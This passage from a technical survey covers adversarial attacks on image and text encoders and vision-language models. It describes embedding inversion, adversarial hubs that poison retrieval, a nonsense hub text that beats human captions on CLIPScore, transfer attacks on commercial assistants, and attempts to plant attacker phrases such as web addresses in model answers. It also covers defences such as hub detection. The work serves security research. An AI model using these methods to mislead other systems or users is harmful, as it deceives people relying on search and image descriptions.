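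If the new encoder can also use the colour, the best choice is (0.2 x3, x2). A and B keep their original embeddings, and an attack can move the first number by at most 0.02, compared with 1 before. The null space is still a line, but it now runs along the texture instead of the colour. The equivalence classes are no smaller, but the images in each one now differ in a way people don't notice.

Fine-tuning can change which images share an embedding, but it can't change the minimum size of the null space or the minimum average number of images per embedding, because the number of pixel values and the number of values in the embedding stay the same. FARE's training objective also does little to separate two photographs that the original encoder confuses, because it trains the new encoder to reproduce the original embeddings, which are nearly the same for both.

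The best evidence for a change like the second one comes from inverting embeddings. Croce and colleagues started with a grey image containing faint noise and adjusted it until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the two embeddings reached an average cosine similarity of 0.99, but the image looked like noise. With a FARE encoder, the similarity reached 1.00 and the image showed the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small text, although the embedding has only 640 numbers. When compared using DINO, a separately trained encoder, the FARE reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 with the originals, while those from ordinary CLIP had 0.07. This agrees with the finding that people recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily.

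The same result holds for text, but more weakly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to reconstruct 100 captions from their embeddings and recovered 46.4% of the words with LEAF, compared with 34.4% with the original encoder. The recovered words were still mostly in the wrong order, so the robust embeddings did not solve CLIP's trouble with word order.

There is also evidence for losses like the first one. The table gives the accuracy that Schlarmann and colleagues measured for ViT-L/14 on unaltered images.

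| Task | Original CLIP | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten broad categories (STL-10) | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| Breeds of pets | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Models of car | 77.9% | 63.8% |
| Types of aircraft | 31.8% | 22.0% |
| Species of flower | 79.2% | 58.1% |
| Land use in satellite pictures | 62.6% | 18.3% |

Accuracy fell most on tasks that depend on small differences or on pictures unlike ImageNet's. Similarly, LLaVA's score for questions about text in pictures fell by about a quarter, from 37.1 to 27.6, while its score for general questions fell by only 8%. Accuracy may have fallen because the embeddings of different flowers now coincide, or because the embeddings moved and no longer fit the unchanged text encoder or language model. Probes trained on the new embeddings could distinguish these explanations.

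Robust accuracy can hide a loss of this kind. One dataset in the LORE paper tests whether a model can tell if a microscope picture of tissue contains a tumour, so guessing gives about 50%. The original ViT-B/32 scored 62.3%. After LORE training at 4/255, the encoder scored 50.0% on clean pictures and between 48.4% and 50.2% under attack. A system that gave the same answer for every picture would do about as well, but these scores still count towards the average robust accuracy.

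The reconstructions show that some invariance remains. When Croce and colleagues repeated the search from different starting noise, some images came out mirrored left to right, which they regard as a difference that does not affect meaning. But mirroring a picture of a dog changes which way the dog is facing, and this is one of the details that vision-language models got wrong on CLIP-blind pairs.

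As with metamers, inversion finds only some of the images that share an embedding, and others may show something completely different. A more demanding test would start from photographs of unrelated objects, change their pixels without limit until their embeddings matched that of a chosen photograph, and then have people label the results. Engstrom and colleagues ran this search on adversarially trained classifiers, but the studies of robust CLIP encoders do not report such a test. They also do not measure how often an ordinary encoder and its robust version each give nearly the same embedding to pictures that people label differently.

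## 2024 to 2026: Single inputs that lie close to thousands of others

The attacks described so far moved an input towards one target. An attacker who wants to disrupt a search engine can gain more from a hub, an item whose embedding is fairly close to those of many unrelated items. The hub only has to be slightly closer to each of them than the correct search result is. Unlike in a collision, the embeddings around a hub can therefore be far from each other and even from the hub.

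### Why many dimensions produce hubs

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point in a dataset appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. With k = 5, the average count is always 5. For 10,000 normally distributed random points in 3 dimensions, the counts were spread almost symmetrically around this average, with a skewness of 0.12. The skewness rose to 2.06 in 20 dimensions and 19.21 in 100, where a few points were among the nearest neighbours of hundreds of others and many were among those of hardly any.

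The hubs were the points closest to the mean of the data. The average squared distance from a point to all the others equals its squared distance from the mean plus the variance of the data, so points near the mean are closer to the others on average. This has little effect in 3 dimensions, because most points have other points very close to them. In 100 dimensions, a typical point is about 14.1 from the others, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. A point two standard deviations closer to the mean than usual is about 13.1 from the others, which is close enough to appear in many of their nearest-neighbour lists.

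When the random points were centred on zero, they did not form hubs under cosine similarity, because no direction was more central than another. The embeddings of CLIP-type encoders mostly point in similar directions, so they have a central direction. *GICDM* (2026) also found hubs in the image encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3 and in the sound encoder CLAP.

Natural hubs cause errors in ordinary searches. *TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to search MSCOCO photographs by caption, and 41% of the wrong results were hub images. Training an encoder to distinguish finer detail can add hubs. *SPECS* (2025) trained a version of CLIP to score detailed captions, but some captions became too similar to many images, which made retrieval worse.

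### One picture at the top of 21,000 searches

Zhang, Suya and colleagues deliberately created hubs in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024). Their attacker adds one picture, such as an advertisement, to a searchable collection and wants it to appear in as many results as possible. The attacker averages the embeddings of 100 typical search texts, then alters the picture by gradient descent to raise its cosine similarity with that average. This is embedding matching with an average as the target. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

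The test used 25,000 captions to search the 5,000 MSCOCO photographs they describe. With ImageBind as the encoder, one altered picture was the top result for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the most frequent natural hub.

This happened because photographs have an average cosine similarity of only 0.311 with their own captions, while the centre of the caption embeddings averages 0.454 with the captions. The altered picture averaged 0.392 with all the captions, so it was closer to a typical caption than that caption's own photograph was.

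The figure of 0.454 is also the highest average cosine that any picture, sound or text can have with the captions, and the altered picture reached 86% of it. If c is the average of the caption embeddings, each of length 1, then any embedding v of length 1 has an average cosine of v·c with them. This is largest when v points in the same direction as c, where it equals the length of c. The maximum depends on how similar the captions are to each other, because the squared length of c is the average cosine over all pairs of captions. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.219 between texts, which gives a maximum of √0.219, or about 0.47.

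The captions around the hub are therefore mostly far apart, and the hub is not a near-collision with a typical caption. Average scores also don't determine which image ranks first in an individual search. A photograph that scores 0.45 with its own caption can still rank first for that caption, and the hub did not rank first for 3,864 captions.

A hundred captions are enough because their average is close to the average of all the captions. Given the figures above, the cosine similarity between the two averages should be about 0.98, compared with 0.85 for a sample of ten. In the experiments, using more than 100 captions brought little improvement.

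### Why search across kinds of input is more exposed

Each row of the table gives results averaged over 100 hubs. "Correct result first" is the share of searches that rank a correct item first.

| Search | Encoder | Correct result first, without hub | Correct result first, with hub | Hub first | Hub in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
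| Text to image | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Text to sound | ImageBind | 10.6% | 7.3% | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| Image to image | ImageBind | 59.2% | 55.7% | 5.5% | 87.7% |

When the query is a text, every genuine photograph lies across the gap between the image and text regions, so even the correct one usually has a low cosine similarity with the query. An attacker can alter a picture so that its embedding moves out of the image region towards the centre of the texts, where no genuine photographs compete with it.

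When the query is an image, the correct results are in the same region as the query and can have very high cosine similarity with it. Two photographs in a CLIP-blind pair, for example, can score above 0.95. A hub at the centre of the images is only moderately close to each of them, so it seldom outranks a photograph that resembles the query. Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. Their image-to-image test also used a different collection with only 200 bird photographs, so reaching the top ten was much easier than among 5,000.

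A hub takes only one place in each list of results. In the first row of the table, the share of captions with their correct photograph in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. A hub does the most damage when a system uses only the first result, or when a person trusts that result most.

An attacker can also target a single subject. Zhang and colleagues divided the captions into 1,000 groups with similar embeddings and made hubs for individual groups. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their own group and for 8.6% of other captions. This test was easy because the attacker had computed the group's centre from the same captions. When the centre came from the captions of a separate video collection, the hubs still ranked first for 91.1% of the MSCOCO captions in their group.

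Attacks made without the encoder's weights depended on a closely related surrogate model for success, as adversarial illusions had. Hubs made on surrogate models ranked first for 76.9% of captions in ImageBind, whose image encoder is related to one of the surrogates, but for only 0.1% in OpenCLIP's ResNet-50.

### A nonsense text that outscores human captions

An attacker can also look for a text that is close to very many images. The semantic collisions of 2020 each imitated one chosen text, whereas Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, searched for a single text that would match almost any photograph. Text cannot change gradually, so they found it in three steps:

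1. Average the embeddings of the photographs in MSCOCO's validation set, each scaled to length 1. By the argument above, this gives the best possible direction.
2. Train a language model to reconstruct captions from their CLIP embeddings, and use it to turn the average into 4,096 candidate texts. Keep the one with the highest average similarity to the photographs.
3. Pick a position in the text at random, try every token in the vocabulary there, and keep the best few versions. Repeat until no replacement raises the average similarity.

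The search needs only embeddings, not gradients. It took about three and a half hours on eight GPUs for the smallest model. The resulting 23-token text begins "today color photo" and continues with fragments such as "dishstaged mms middle". Its embedding had moved out of the region of ordinary texts and towards the centre of the image embeddings.

The researchers tested the texts with CLIPScore, a common measure of caption quality. CLIPScore compares a caption directly with its image, so it needs no human caption. It multiplies the cosine between the two by 2.5 and counts negative values as zero. The table shows four of the ten models, each with its own hub text. The test photographs came from MSCOCO and from nocaps, which has more kinds of objects. "Wins" is the share of photographs for which the hub text scored higher than a human caption.

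| Model | MSCOCO: human, hub text | Wins | nocaps: human, hub text | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.759, 0.842 | 78.6% | 0.758, 0.814 | 71.1% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.639, 0.649 | 54.7% | 0.623, 0.622 | 49.5% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.771, 0.825 | 65.9% | 0.759, 0.716 | 35.4% |
| Apple ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 0.837, 1.023 | 90.0% | 0.841, 0.814 | 41.1% |

On MSCOCO, the hub text had a higher average score than the human captions in all ten models. On nocaps it did so in five, so part of its advantage came from tuning it on MSCOCO photographs. For ViT-B/32, the difference on MSCOCO is only 0.03 in cosine, but a captioning program that printed the hub text for every picture would still get a better CLIPScore than the human captions and the captioning model BLIP-2, which scored 0.739.

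Apple's model agrees well with human judgements of ordinary captions, yet it scored the nonsense higher for 90% of the MSCOCO photographs. Agreement on ordinary captions is therefore weak evidence that the scores are reliable for strings nobody would write. This matters most when developers select or train captioning systems to maximise CLIPScore, because doing so may favour such strings. Deguchi and colleagues expect that a language model or a different encoder could filter them out, but did not test a filter. They warn that a filter that removes improbable wording might also remove captions with technical terms.

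The hub text also disrupts searches for captions that match an image. Adding it once to the MSCOCO captions lowered the share of correct first results from 50.5% to 44.2% for ViT-B/32, and from 70.4% to 41.1% for Apple's model. Adding an ordinary caption had no such effect. Adding 1,000 copies of the hub text lowered the share of correct captions among the first 1,000 results from 99.0% to 52.2% for ViT-B/32.

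### Closing the gap between images and texts

In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (September 2026), Sato, Kiyama and colleagues found that closing the modality gap can concentrate a classifier's predictions on a few classes. This matters because the gap leaves room for hubs, so closing it might seem a natural defence. They call the effect prediction-level hubness, which concerns how often the classifier chooses each label rather than how often an item appears among nearest neighbours.

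Let g be the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. The simplest correction replaces every image embedding x with x − αg and every class text t with t + αg. At α = 0.5, the two averages coincide. Before the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the new score is

(x − αg)·(t + αg) = x·t + α x·g − α g·t − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, only the first and third terms differ between classes. The third term does not depend on the image, so it adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each class. Suppose an image of a cat scores 0.30 for "cat" and 0.28 for "dog", and g·t is −0.4 for "cat" and −0.5 for "dog". At α = 0.5, "cat" gains 0.20 and "dog" gains 0.25, so "dog" now scores higher, as it does for every other image in which "cat" had led by less than 0.05.

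Across ten image collections, a small correction improved accuracy on average and a larger one reduced it. At the worst settings, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong, and on average 67% of these errors in a collection went to its five most common wrong labels. Subtracting the bonus from the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy in most collections, which is good evidence that the bonus was a cause. CLIPRefine, a method that retrains CLIP, narrowed the gap without a similar concentration, so the problem is avoidable. Sato and colleagues limit their conclusions to classification.

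Alomari and colleagues found that removing the gap worsened retrieval in every CLIP model they tested. They instead looked for directions in which images and texts agree more for high-scoring wrong results than for true pairs. Across 21 models, shrinking these directions by 10% and then applying a smaller second correction lowered the median share of misses where the wrong result was a hub from 28% to 19%. They tested only natural hubs and did not test deliberately created ones.

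### Rescoring and detecting hubs

Another defence corrects the scores during the search. Querybank normalisation keeps a bank of typical searches and records each item's similarities p₁, p₂, … to the bank searches that fit it best. If the item that ranks first for a new search was among the top results for at least one bank search, its score s becomes

e^(βs) / (e^(βp₁) + e^(βp₂) + …)

where β sets the strength of the correction. An item that is close to many typical searches has a large denominator and drops in the ranking. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) shows that a related method is equivalent to adding a fixed correction to each item's similarity.

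Zhang and colleagues found that this defence works well against general hubs. It reduced the share of captions for which the hub ranked first from 85.1% to 0%, although the hub still reached the top ten for 12.2%. Against hubs aimed at one group of captions, the share fell only from 100% to 95.3%, even though the attack was not designed to evade the defence. The correction is too small in these cases because few searches in the bank concern the chosen subject.

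The defence also has to process every new item before it appears in results, which takes a lot of computation for a large collection. If the system updates its records only occasionally, the defence does not affect a new hub until the next update. With a version that needs less computation, general hubs reached the top ten for 45.2% of captions. Compressing, blurring or otherwise transforming the pictures made ordinary searches less accurate, and hubs prepared for these transformations still came first for 24.6% of captions.

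Other defences try to find and remove hubs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Cisco that runs thousands of sample searches and flags items that appear in the results unusually often, especially for unrelated subjects. In collections of about 5,000 items with ten planted hubs, nine of the ten highest-scoring items were planted, and the top 20 included all ten. The researchers optimised the planted embeddings directly instead of altering real pictures, and they did not test attackers who try to avoid detection.

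The tool failed in a test with ten planted hubs aimed at particular subjects and 15 harmless general hubs. It was allowed only ten alerts, and all ten flagged harmless hubs. Repeating the scan with searches on the targeted subject found all the planted hubs.

Pathak and Sharma's *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) instead checks text documents before they enter a collection. The system holds back a document if it would reach the top ten for more than about 0.07% (roughly four) of 5,571 test searches. It caught all the general hubs and, at the main test setting, all the hubs aimed at one subject. It caught 91% of subject hubs made of actual words, which are harder to optimise than free vectors.

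Checking each subject separately brought no reliable improvement. Pathak and Sharma think this is because embeddings of different subjects point in similar directions, so a hub for one subject also appears in searches on others. Their result seems to conflict with Cisco's, possibly because the two systems raise alerts differently. Cisco's test allowed a fixed number of alerts, which harmless hubs could use up, while Pathak and Sharma's fixed threshold can flag any number of documents.

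The threshold also held back 86% of natural hubs, because the test cannot distinguish a document that many searches retrieve by accident from one that an attacker designed. Pathak and Sharma therefore suggest considering where a document came from as well. Their test missed some hubs in research on COVID-19, a small, isolated subject area where a hub can attract many searches on its own subject and few on any other.

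## 2025 to 2026: Attacks that carry over to commercial models

The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini keep these models' weights secret, so attackers prepare altered pictures on open encoders instead. In 2025, these pictures misled GPT-4o more than 90% of the time. Earlier experiments had suggested that this approach would rarely work. Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers made for a standard ResNet-50, and only 3% of the adversarial illusions made on open models worked directly on Amazon's Titan.

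There are three possible explanations for why these attacks carry over. The commercial model may contain an open encoder or a modified version of one. It may have learned from pictures and captions similar to those used to train the open encoders. Or networks that learn to recognise objects may come to rely on similar features, even if their designs and training data differ. Outsiders cannot inspect the commercial models, so the evidence comes from varying the open encoders used to create the attacks and seeing how the success rate changes.

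### M-Attack

AttackVLM, a 2023 attack, altered a picture so that its features in an open encoder matched those of another picture, which worked better than matching those of a text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried it on GPT-4o in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, and it succeeded for 2% of pictures. Two later attacks that used several encoders, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack, succeeded for 9% and 42%. The failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture and had little recognisable structure. The commercial models often described these pictures in vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract".

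Li and colleagues' method, M-Attack, alters a picture over 300 steps. Each step takes a random crop covering between half and all of the altered picture and enlarges it to full size. It then adjusts the pixels to raise the crop's cosine similarity with a crop of the target picture, averaged over three CLIP encoders. Because each crop has to resemble the target by itself, details of the target build up in many places, especially near the centre, which most crops include.

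The test used 100 pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with a budget of 16/255. Each commercial model described the altered picture and the target, and the attack counted as a success if an automatic similarity score for the two descriptions was above 0.3. M-Attack succeeded for 95% of pictures on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1 and 78% on Gemini 2.0, but only 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

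Without cropping, the altered pictures reached the highest similarity to their targets in the open encoders but misled the commercial models least often. This is likely because unrestricted embedding matching exploits peculiarities of the encoders it runs on.

### Newer attacks and newer models

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that M-Attack's steps often work against each other. Moving a crop by a few pixels changes every patch a vision transformer receives. When two crops overlapped by less than 80%, their gradients had a cosine similarity below 0.1, even where they covered the same pixels.

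The successor, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part common to all crops and a part specific to one crop, with variance σ². Averaging K crops keeps the common part and leaves a variance of at most

σ²/K + (K − 1)ρσ²/K

where ρ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts. If these parts are uncorrelated, ten crops reduce the variance to a tenth. M-Attack-V2 also uses four encoders instead of three and adds two pictures similar to the target as further targets.

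*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces VISTA, an attack that focuses on where to change the picture. VISTA covers parts of the original with grey squares and queries a vision-language model about the result. It gives more of the perturbation budget to regions that strongly affect the answers, then changes the picture to match the target in eight open encoders. One version queries the open model Qwen3-VL and sends the commercial model nothing in advance. The other sends the commercial model 121 queries per picture.

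Both teams also ran the original M-Attack. The table gives success rates for 100 image pairs at a budget of 16/255, with the same threshold of 0.3 and no advance queries to the commercial model. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the answers for M-Attack-V2. For VISTA, three people checked 300 of the automatic judgements and counted 77.7% of the attacks as successful, compared with 79.3% under automatic scoring.

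| Tests by | Commercial model | M-Attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (VISTA) | GPT-5 | 96% | 93% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 64% |
| Zhao and colleagues (M-Attack-V2) | GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |

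When VISTA used queries, its rates rose to 97% on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test used only 100 pairs, so VISTA's results on GPT-5 and Gemini are too close to M-Attack's to show an advantage. Its advantage on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

The rates for the GPT-6 models are less certain because they varied between tests. In another test by Zhao and colleagues with the same settings, M-Attack-V2 succeeded for 68% of pictures on GPT-6 Astra and 58% on GPT-6 Luna. In a larger test of 1,000 pairs, it succeeded for 53% on Astra, 52% on Sol and 61% on Luna, compared with 26% to 32% for M-Attack.

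Newer models are not always harder to mislead. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, M-Attack succeeded for 98% of pictures on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. On GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded for only 40%. GPT-4o judged the GPT-5 test and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the Astra test, so part of the drop could come from a stricter judge. But GPT-6.1 Sol also counted 95% of the attacks on Grok 4.7 as successful, so strictness is unlikely to explain most of the drop. On Claude, the success rate seems to have risen from 9% on Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Sonnet 5.5, although these two rates come from different papers and judges.

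Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found lower success rates on newer models in a different kind of test. They changed a picture by at most 2/255, replaced one word of its caption and asked the model whether the two matched. SGA, an attack from 2023, succeeded about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, 33% on GPT-5 Nano and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Their own attack, SimVLA, did slightly better on all four and reached 56% on GPT-5.4 and 45% on GPT-5.5.

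These rates are weak evidence of how well altered pictures work alone. If the new word changes what the caption describes, a model is right to report a mismatch. In a retrieval test on CLIP, replacing a word made 29% of the correct matches fail, compared with 8% when only the picture was altered.

### Disturbing an answer and planting a chosen one

A similarity score of 0.3 is a lenient threshold for success. Raising it to 0.5 lowers VISTA's success rates with queries from 97% to 69% on GPT-5, from 85% to 59% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 70% to 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

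Li and colleagues labelled each target with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", which give another measure of how much of the target comes through. GPT-4o's descriptions of M-Attack's pictures contained at least one keyword 82% of the time, but all of them only 13% of the time. VISTA's advantage on Claude did not extend to detail on GPT-5, where VISTA with queries produced at least two of three keywords in 39% of cases, compared with 63% for M-Attack.

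In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured separately whether an attack changes a model's answer and whether it plants the attacker's chosen phrase, such as a web address or a request for payment. They first optimised an image to make open models output the phrase in reply to many questions. A second network then converted this image into a perturbation of at most 16/255 for ordinary photographs. They tested four open models with seven photographs and seven phrases, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers to the original and altered photographs.

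The answers differed in 66.4% of pairs, but only 0.756% (50 answers) contained any trace of the chosen content, and two contained the exact phrase or something close to it. Most of these cases involved screenshots or documents, where a model is already likely to copy out text.

The 66.4% figure also combines very different results from different models. BLIP-2's answers did not change in any of its 2,205 pairs, even though the attackers had used BLIP-2 to prepare the image. The other models' answers therefore changed in more than 99% of their pairs.

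The low rate for planted phrases is consistent with the results for M-Attack, because a web address has to be correct character by character, whereas a description can vary and still fit the target scene. Liu and Lao also found that their second step erases part of the phrase, so a different attack might plant phrases more often. They tested only open models, so their results do not measure the risk to commercial ones.

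### Smaller changes and processed pictures

People can sometimes see the alterations at a budget of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues mixed altered and unaltered pictures and asked participants to label each one. Participants recognised 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, and mislabelled few of the unaltered ones.

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 98% of pictures with Grok 4.7, but on only 44% with GPT-6 Astra and 51% with GPT-6.1 Sol. At 4/255, no tested attack had a success rate above 20% on the GPT-6 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more resistant to small changes. Even with queries, VISTA's success rate on that model was at most 5% at 8/255.

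JPEG compression offers little protection. After compression at quality 75, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded for 97% of pictures on GPT-4o, 82% on Gemini 2.5 and 68% on Claude 3.7. Diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and uses an image generator to remove it, worked much better. A mild version reduced the rates to 72%, 56% and 20%, and a strong one reduced them to 8% or less. But the strong version comes close to generating a new picture, so it may lose details that the user needs.

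### Does the commercial model contain a public encoder?

Some attacks probably transfer between open models because the models reuse the same encoders. For example, ImageBind's image encoder started from CLIP, and illusions made on CLIP models worked on it every time. If reuse were the main reason attacks succeed on commercial models, models known to contain a public encoder should be the easiest to mislead.

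VISTA succeeded for 81% of pictures on LLaVA-1.5 and 93% on GPT-5, even though the eight encoders it uses include LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder. M-Attack succeeded for 69% on LLaVA-1.5 and 96% on GPT-5. Differences in how well the two models describe pictures may explain part of the gap, but an attacker can reach a high success rate without the target model's own encoder.

Zhao and colleagues found stronger evidence by testing different pairs of open encoders. The table gives the success rate for each pair at a budget of 16/255.

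| Open encoders | Patch size in pixels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 | 14 × 14 | 91% | 81% | 5% |
| Two CLIP | 14 × 14 | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| Two CLIP | 16 × 16 | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| Two CLIP | 32 × 32 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

DINOv2 is trained very differently from CLIP, without any text. Adversarial images made using DINOv2 misled GPT-4o 91% of the time, and those made using CLIP misled it 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the patch size. GPT-4o's encoder is unlikely to be a close copy of both.

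### Training data, patch size and shared features

The same table shows that similar training data is not enough for transfer. The 16-pixel-patch and 32-pixel-patch CLIP pairs each combined an encoder trained by OpenAI with one trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions. The two pairs differed mainly in patch size, but the success rate on Claude 3.7 was 16% with the smaller patches and 70% with the larger ones. This could mean Claude 3.7 processes images at a coarser scale than the other models, though outsiders cannot check its architecture.

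Patch size can also matter more than training data when attacks transfer between open encoders. Zhao and colleagues used one encoder to alter 1,000 pictures, then measured the pictures' similarity to their targets in other encoders. In OpenAI's CLIP with 32-pixel patches, pictures altered with a LAION encoder of the same patch size scored 0.58. Those altered with OpenAI's 16-pixel encoder, which was trained on the same data as the 32-pixel one, scored 0.37, only slightly higher than those altered with DINOv2 (0.30 to 0.32).

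In another comparison, training data mattered more than patch size. Pictures from the LAION encoder with 32-pixel patches scored 0.61 in the LAION encoder with 16-pixel patches, while pictures from OpenAI's 16-pixel encoder scored 0.53 there.

M-Attack-V2 also worked when it altered chest X-rays or satellite photographs. On GPT-4o, it succeeded for 97% of the X-rays and 93% of the satellite photographs. On Claude 3.7, it succeeded for 83% and 73%. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack does not depend on familiar photographs. But the targets were still ordinary photographs, so the attack may still depend on the commercial models having been trained on such pictures.

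The idea that encoders share features fits the most results. A perturbation that works on several different encoders is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one, and attacks prepared on more varied encoders transfer better. Adding DINOv2 and the vision-language model InternVL3-1B to M-Attack-V2's four CLIP encoders raised its success rate on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points. X-Transfer, an attack from 2025, uses a single perturbation that works across many images and models. This perturbation cannot depend on the details of one image or encoder, so it must exploit something the models have in common.

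Pushing an attack further on one model can make it transfer worse, as M-Attack's results without cropping also suggest. SGA's last stage lowers the similarity between the altered picture and caption on the model used to prepare them. When Ren and colleagues left this stage out, the pairs stayed slightly more similar on that model, but the attack broke 35.7% of CLIP's correct matches, up from 32.4%.

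VISTA's results suggest that models also rely on similar parts of a picture. Without the step that finds influential regions, its success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 70% to 19%, even with the same eight encoders. When Qwen3-VL's answers determined the regions instead of Claude's, the rate was 64%, so most of the information the attack needed about Claude could come from another company's model.

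Networks may learn similar features because they learn from similar pictures, so training data and shared features are not fully separate explanations. A direct test would require varying the commercial model's own training data, which none of these experiments does.

### The language model's part

The language model also affects whether an altered picture changes the answer. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to alter 200 photographs, within a budget of 16/255, so that the model would describe them as "A coconut." The attack's first stage targeted only the image encoder. It reached the researchers' threshold for success on 47 photographs and fell short on the other 153. The model's answer mentioned a coconut for 38 of the 47 but not for the remaining 9.

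They then tracked the rank of "coconut" among the 152,064 words and word pieces that the model can produce. In the data entering the language model, the attack moved "coconut" up by an average of 5,724 places for the 38 susceptible photographs and 3,619 places for a sample of 50 resistant ones. By the last layer, "coconut" was still 3,754 places higher than normal for the susceptible photographs but 1,580 places lower than normal for the resistant ones. The two groups separated around layers 15 to 18 of 28.

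Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model determines the outcome by amplifying the altered signal in some cases and suppressing it in others. The change between the first and last layers is good evidence that the language model plays a part. However, the signal entering it was already more than 50% larger for the susceptible photographs, and the researchers had defined the groups by whether the attack on the encoder succeeded. A simple classifier could also predict the group fairly well from the data entering the language model, so the encoder probably contributes too. The measurements cover one model and one target caption, and the researchers did not intervene in the layers to test whether they cause the difference.

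The researchers also report that, after the word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 photographs, altered or not. They call this a constant of the model's architecture. But a model that uses the picture should rank "coconut" differently for a truck and a bird, so it is more likely that the measurement did not depend on the picture.

A commercial model could become more resistant through changes to its encoder, its language model or its image preprocessing. Tests that record only the answers cannot show which of these explains the lower rates on GPT-6.

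Longer written reasoning has so far provided little protection. M-Attack succeeded for 98% of pictures on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, 96% at medium and 93% at high. Extended thinking lowered VISTA's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 64% to 60%. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps little because it takes place in text, while the reasoning and ordinary versions of a model process images with similar components. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's o3 flagged the centre of an altered picture as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final answer still resembled the target.

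## 2025 to 2026: Proofs about exact collisions

Experiments can measure near-collisions, which are all an attacker needs, but they can't rule out exact collisions because nobody can check every pair of inputs. For text, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in exact arithmetic a language model almost never gives two different prompts the same internal state. For images, Cakiroglu and colleagues proved under what conditions resizing can make two visibly different pictures identical before a vision-language model receives them.

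### Why different prompts almost never share a state

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the prompt. In a decoder-only model, the usual design for chatbots, each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last token's state depends on the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from this last state, which has a fixed length and so acts like an embedding of the prompt.

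The theorem applies to a fixed vocabulary and maximum prompt length. It assumes that the model's parameters start at random values drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, and that training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, any two different prompts then have different last-token states in the final layer, so the map from prompts to these states is injective.

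This is possible even though many parts of the model are many-to-one. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average from a list of numbers, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) give the same output. But a many-to-one function can still separate a particular finite set of inputs. Squaring gives 2 and −2 the same result, yet it separates 1, 2 and 3. The possible prompts are also a finite set.

The theorem also allows many prompts to lead to the same answer, because it concerns the internal state, and two different states can both lead to the answer "yes". According to a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, thousands of social media users posted ChatGPT screenshots as supposed counterexamples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to the full list of next-token probabilities, under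 the same assumptions.

The proof holds two prompts fixed and varies the parameters. Let r(s; θ) be the last-token state for prompt s when the model has parameters θ. For prompts s and s′, define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

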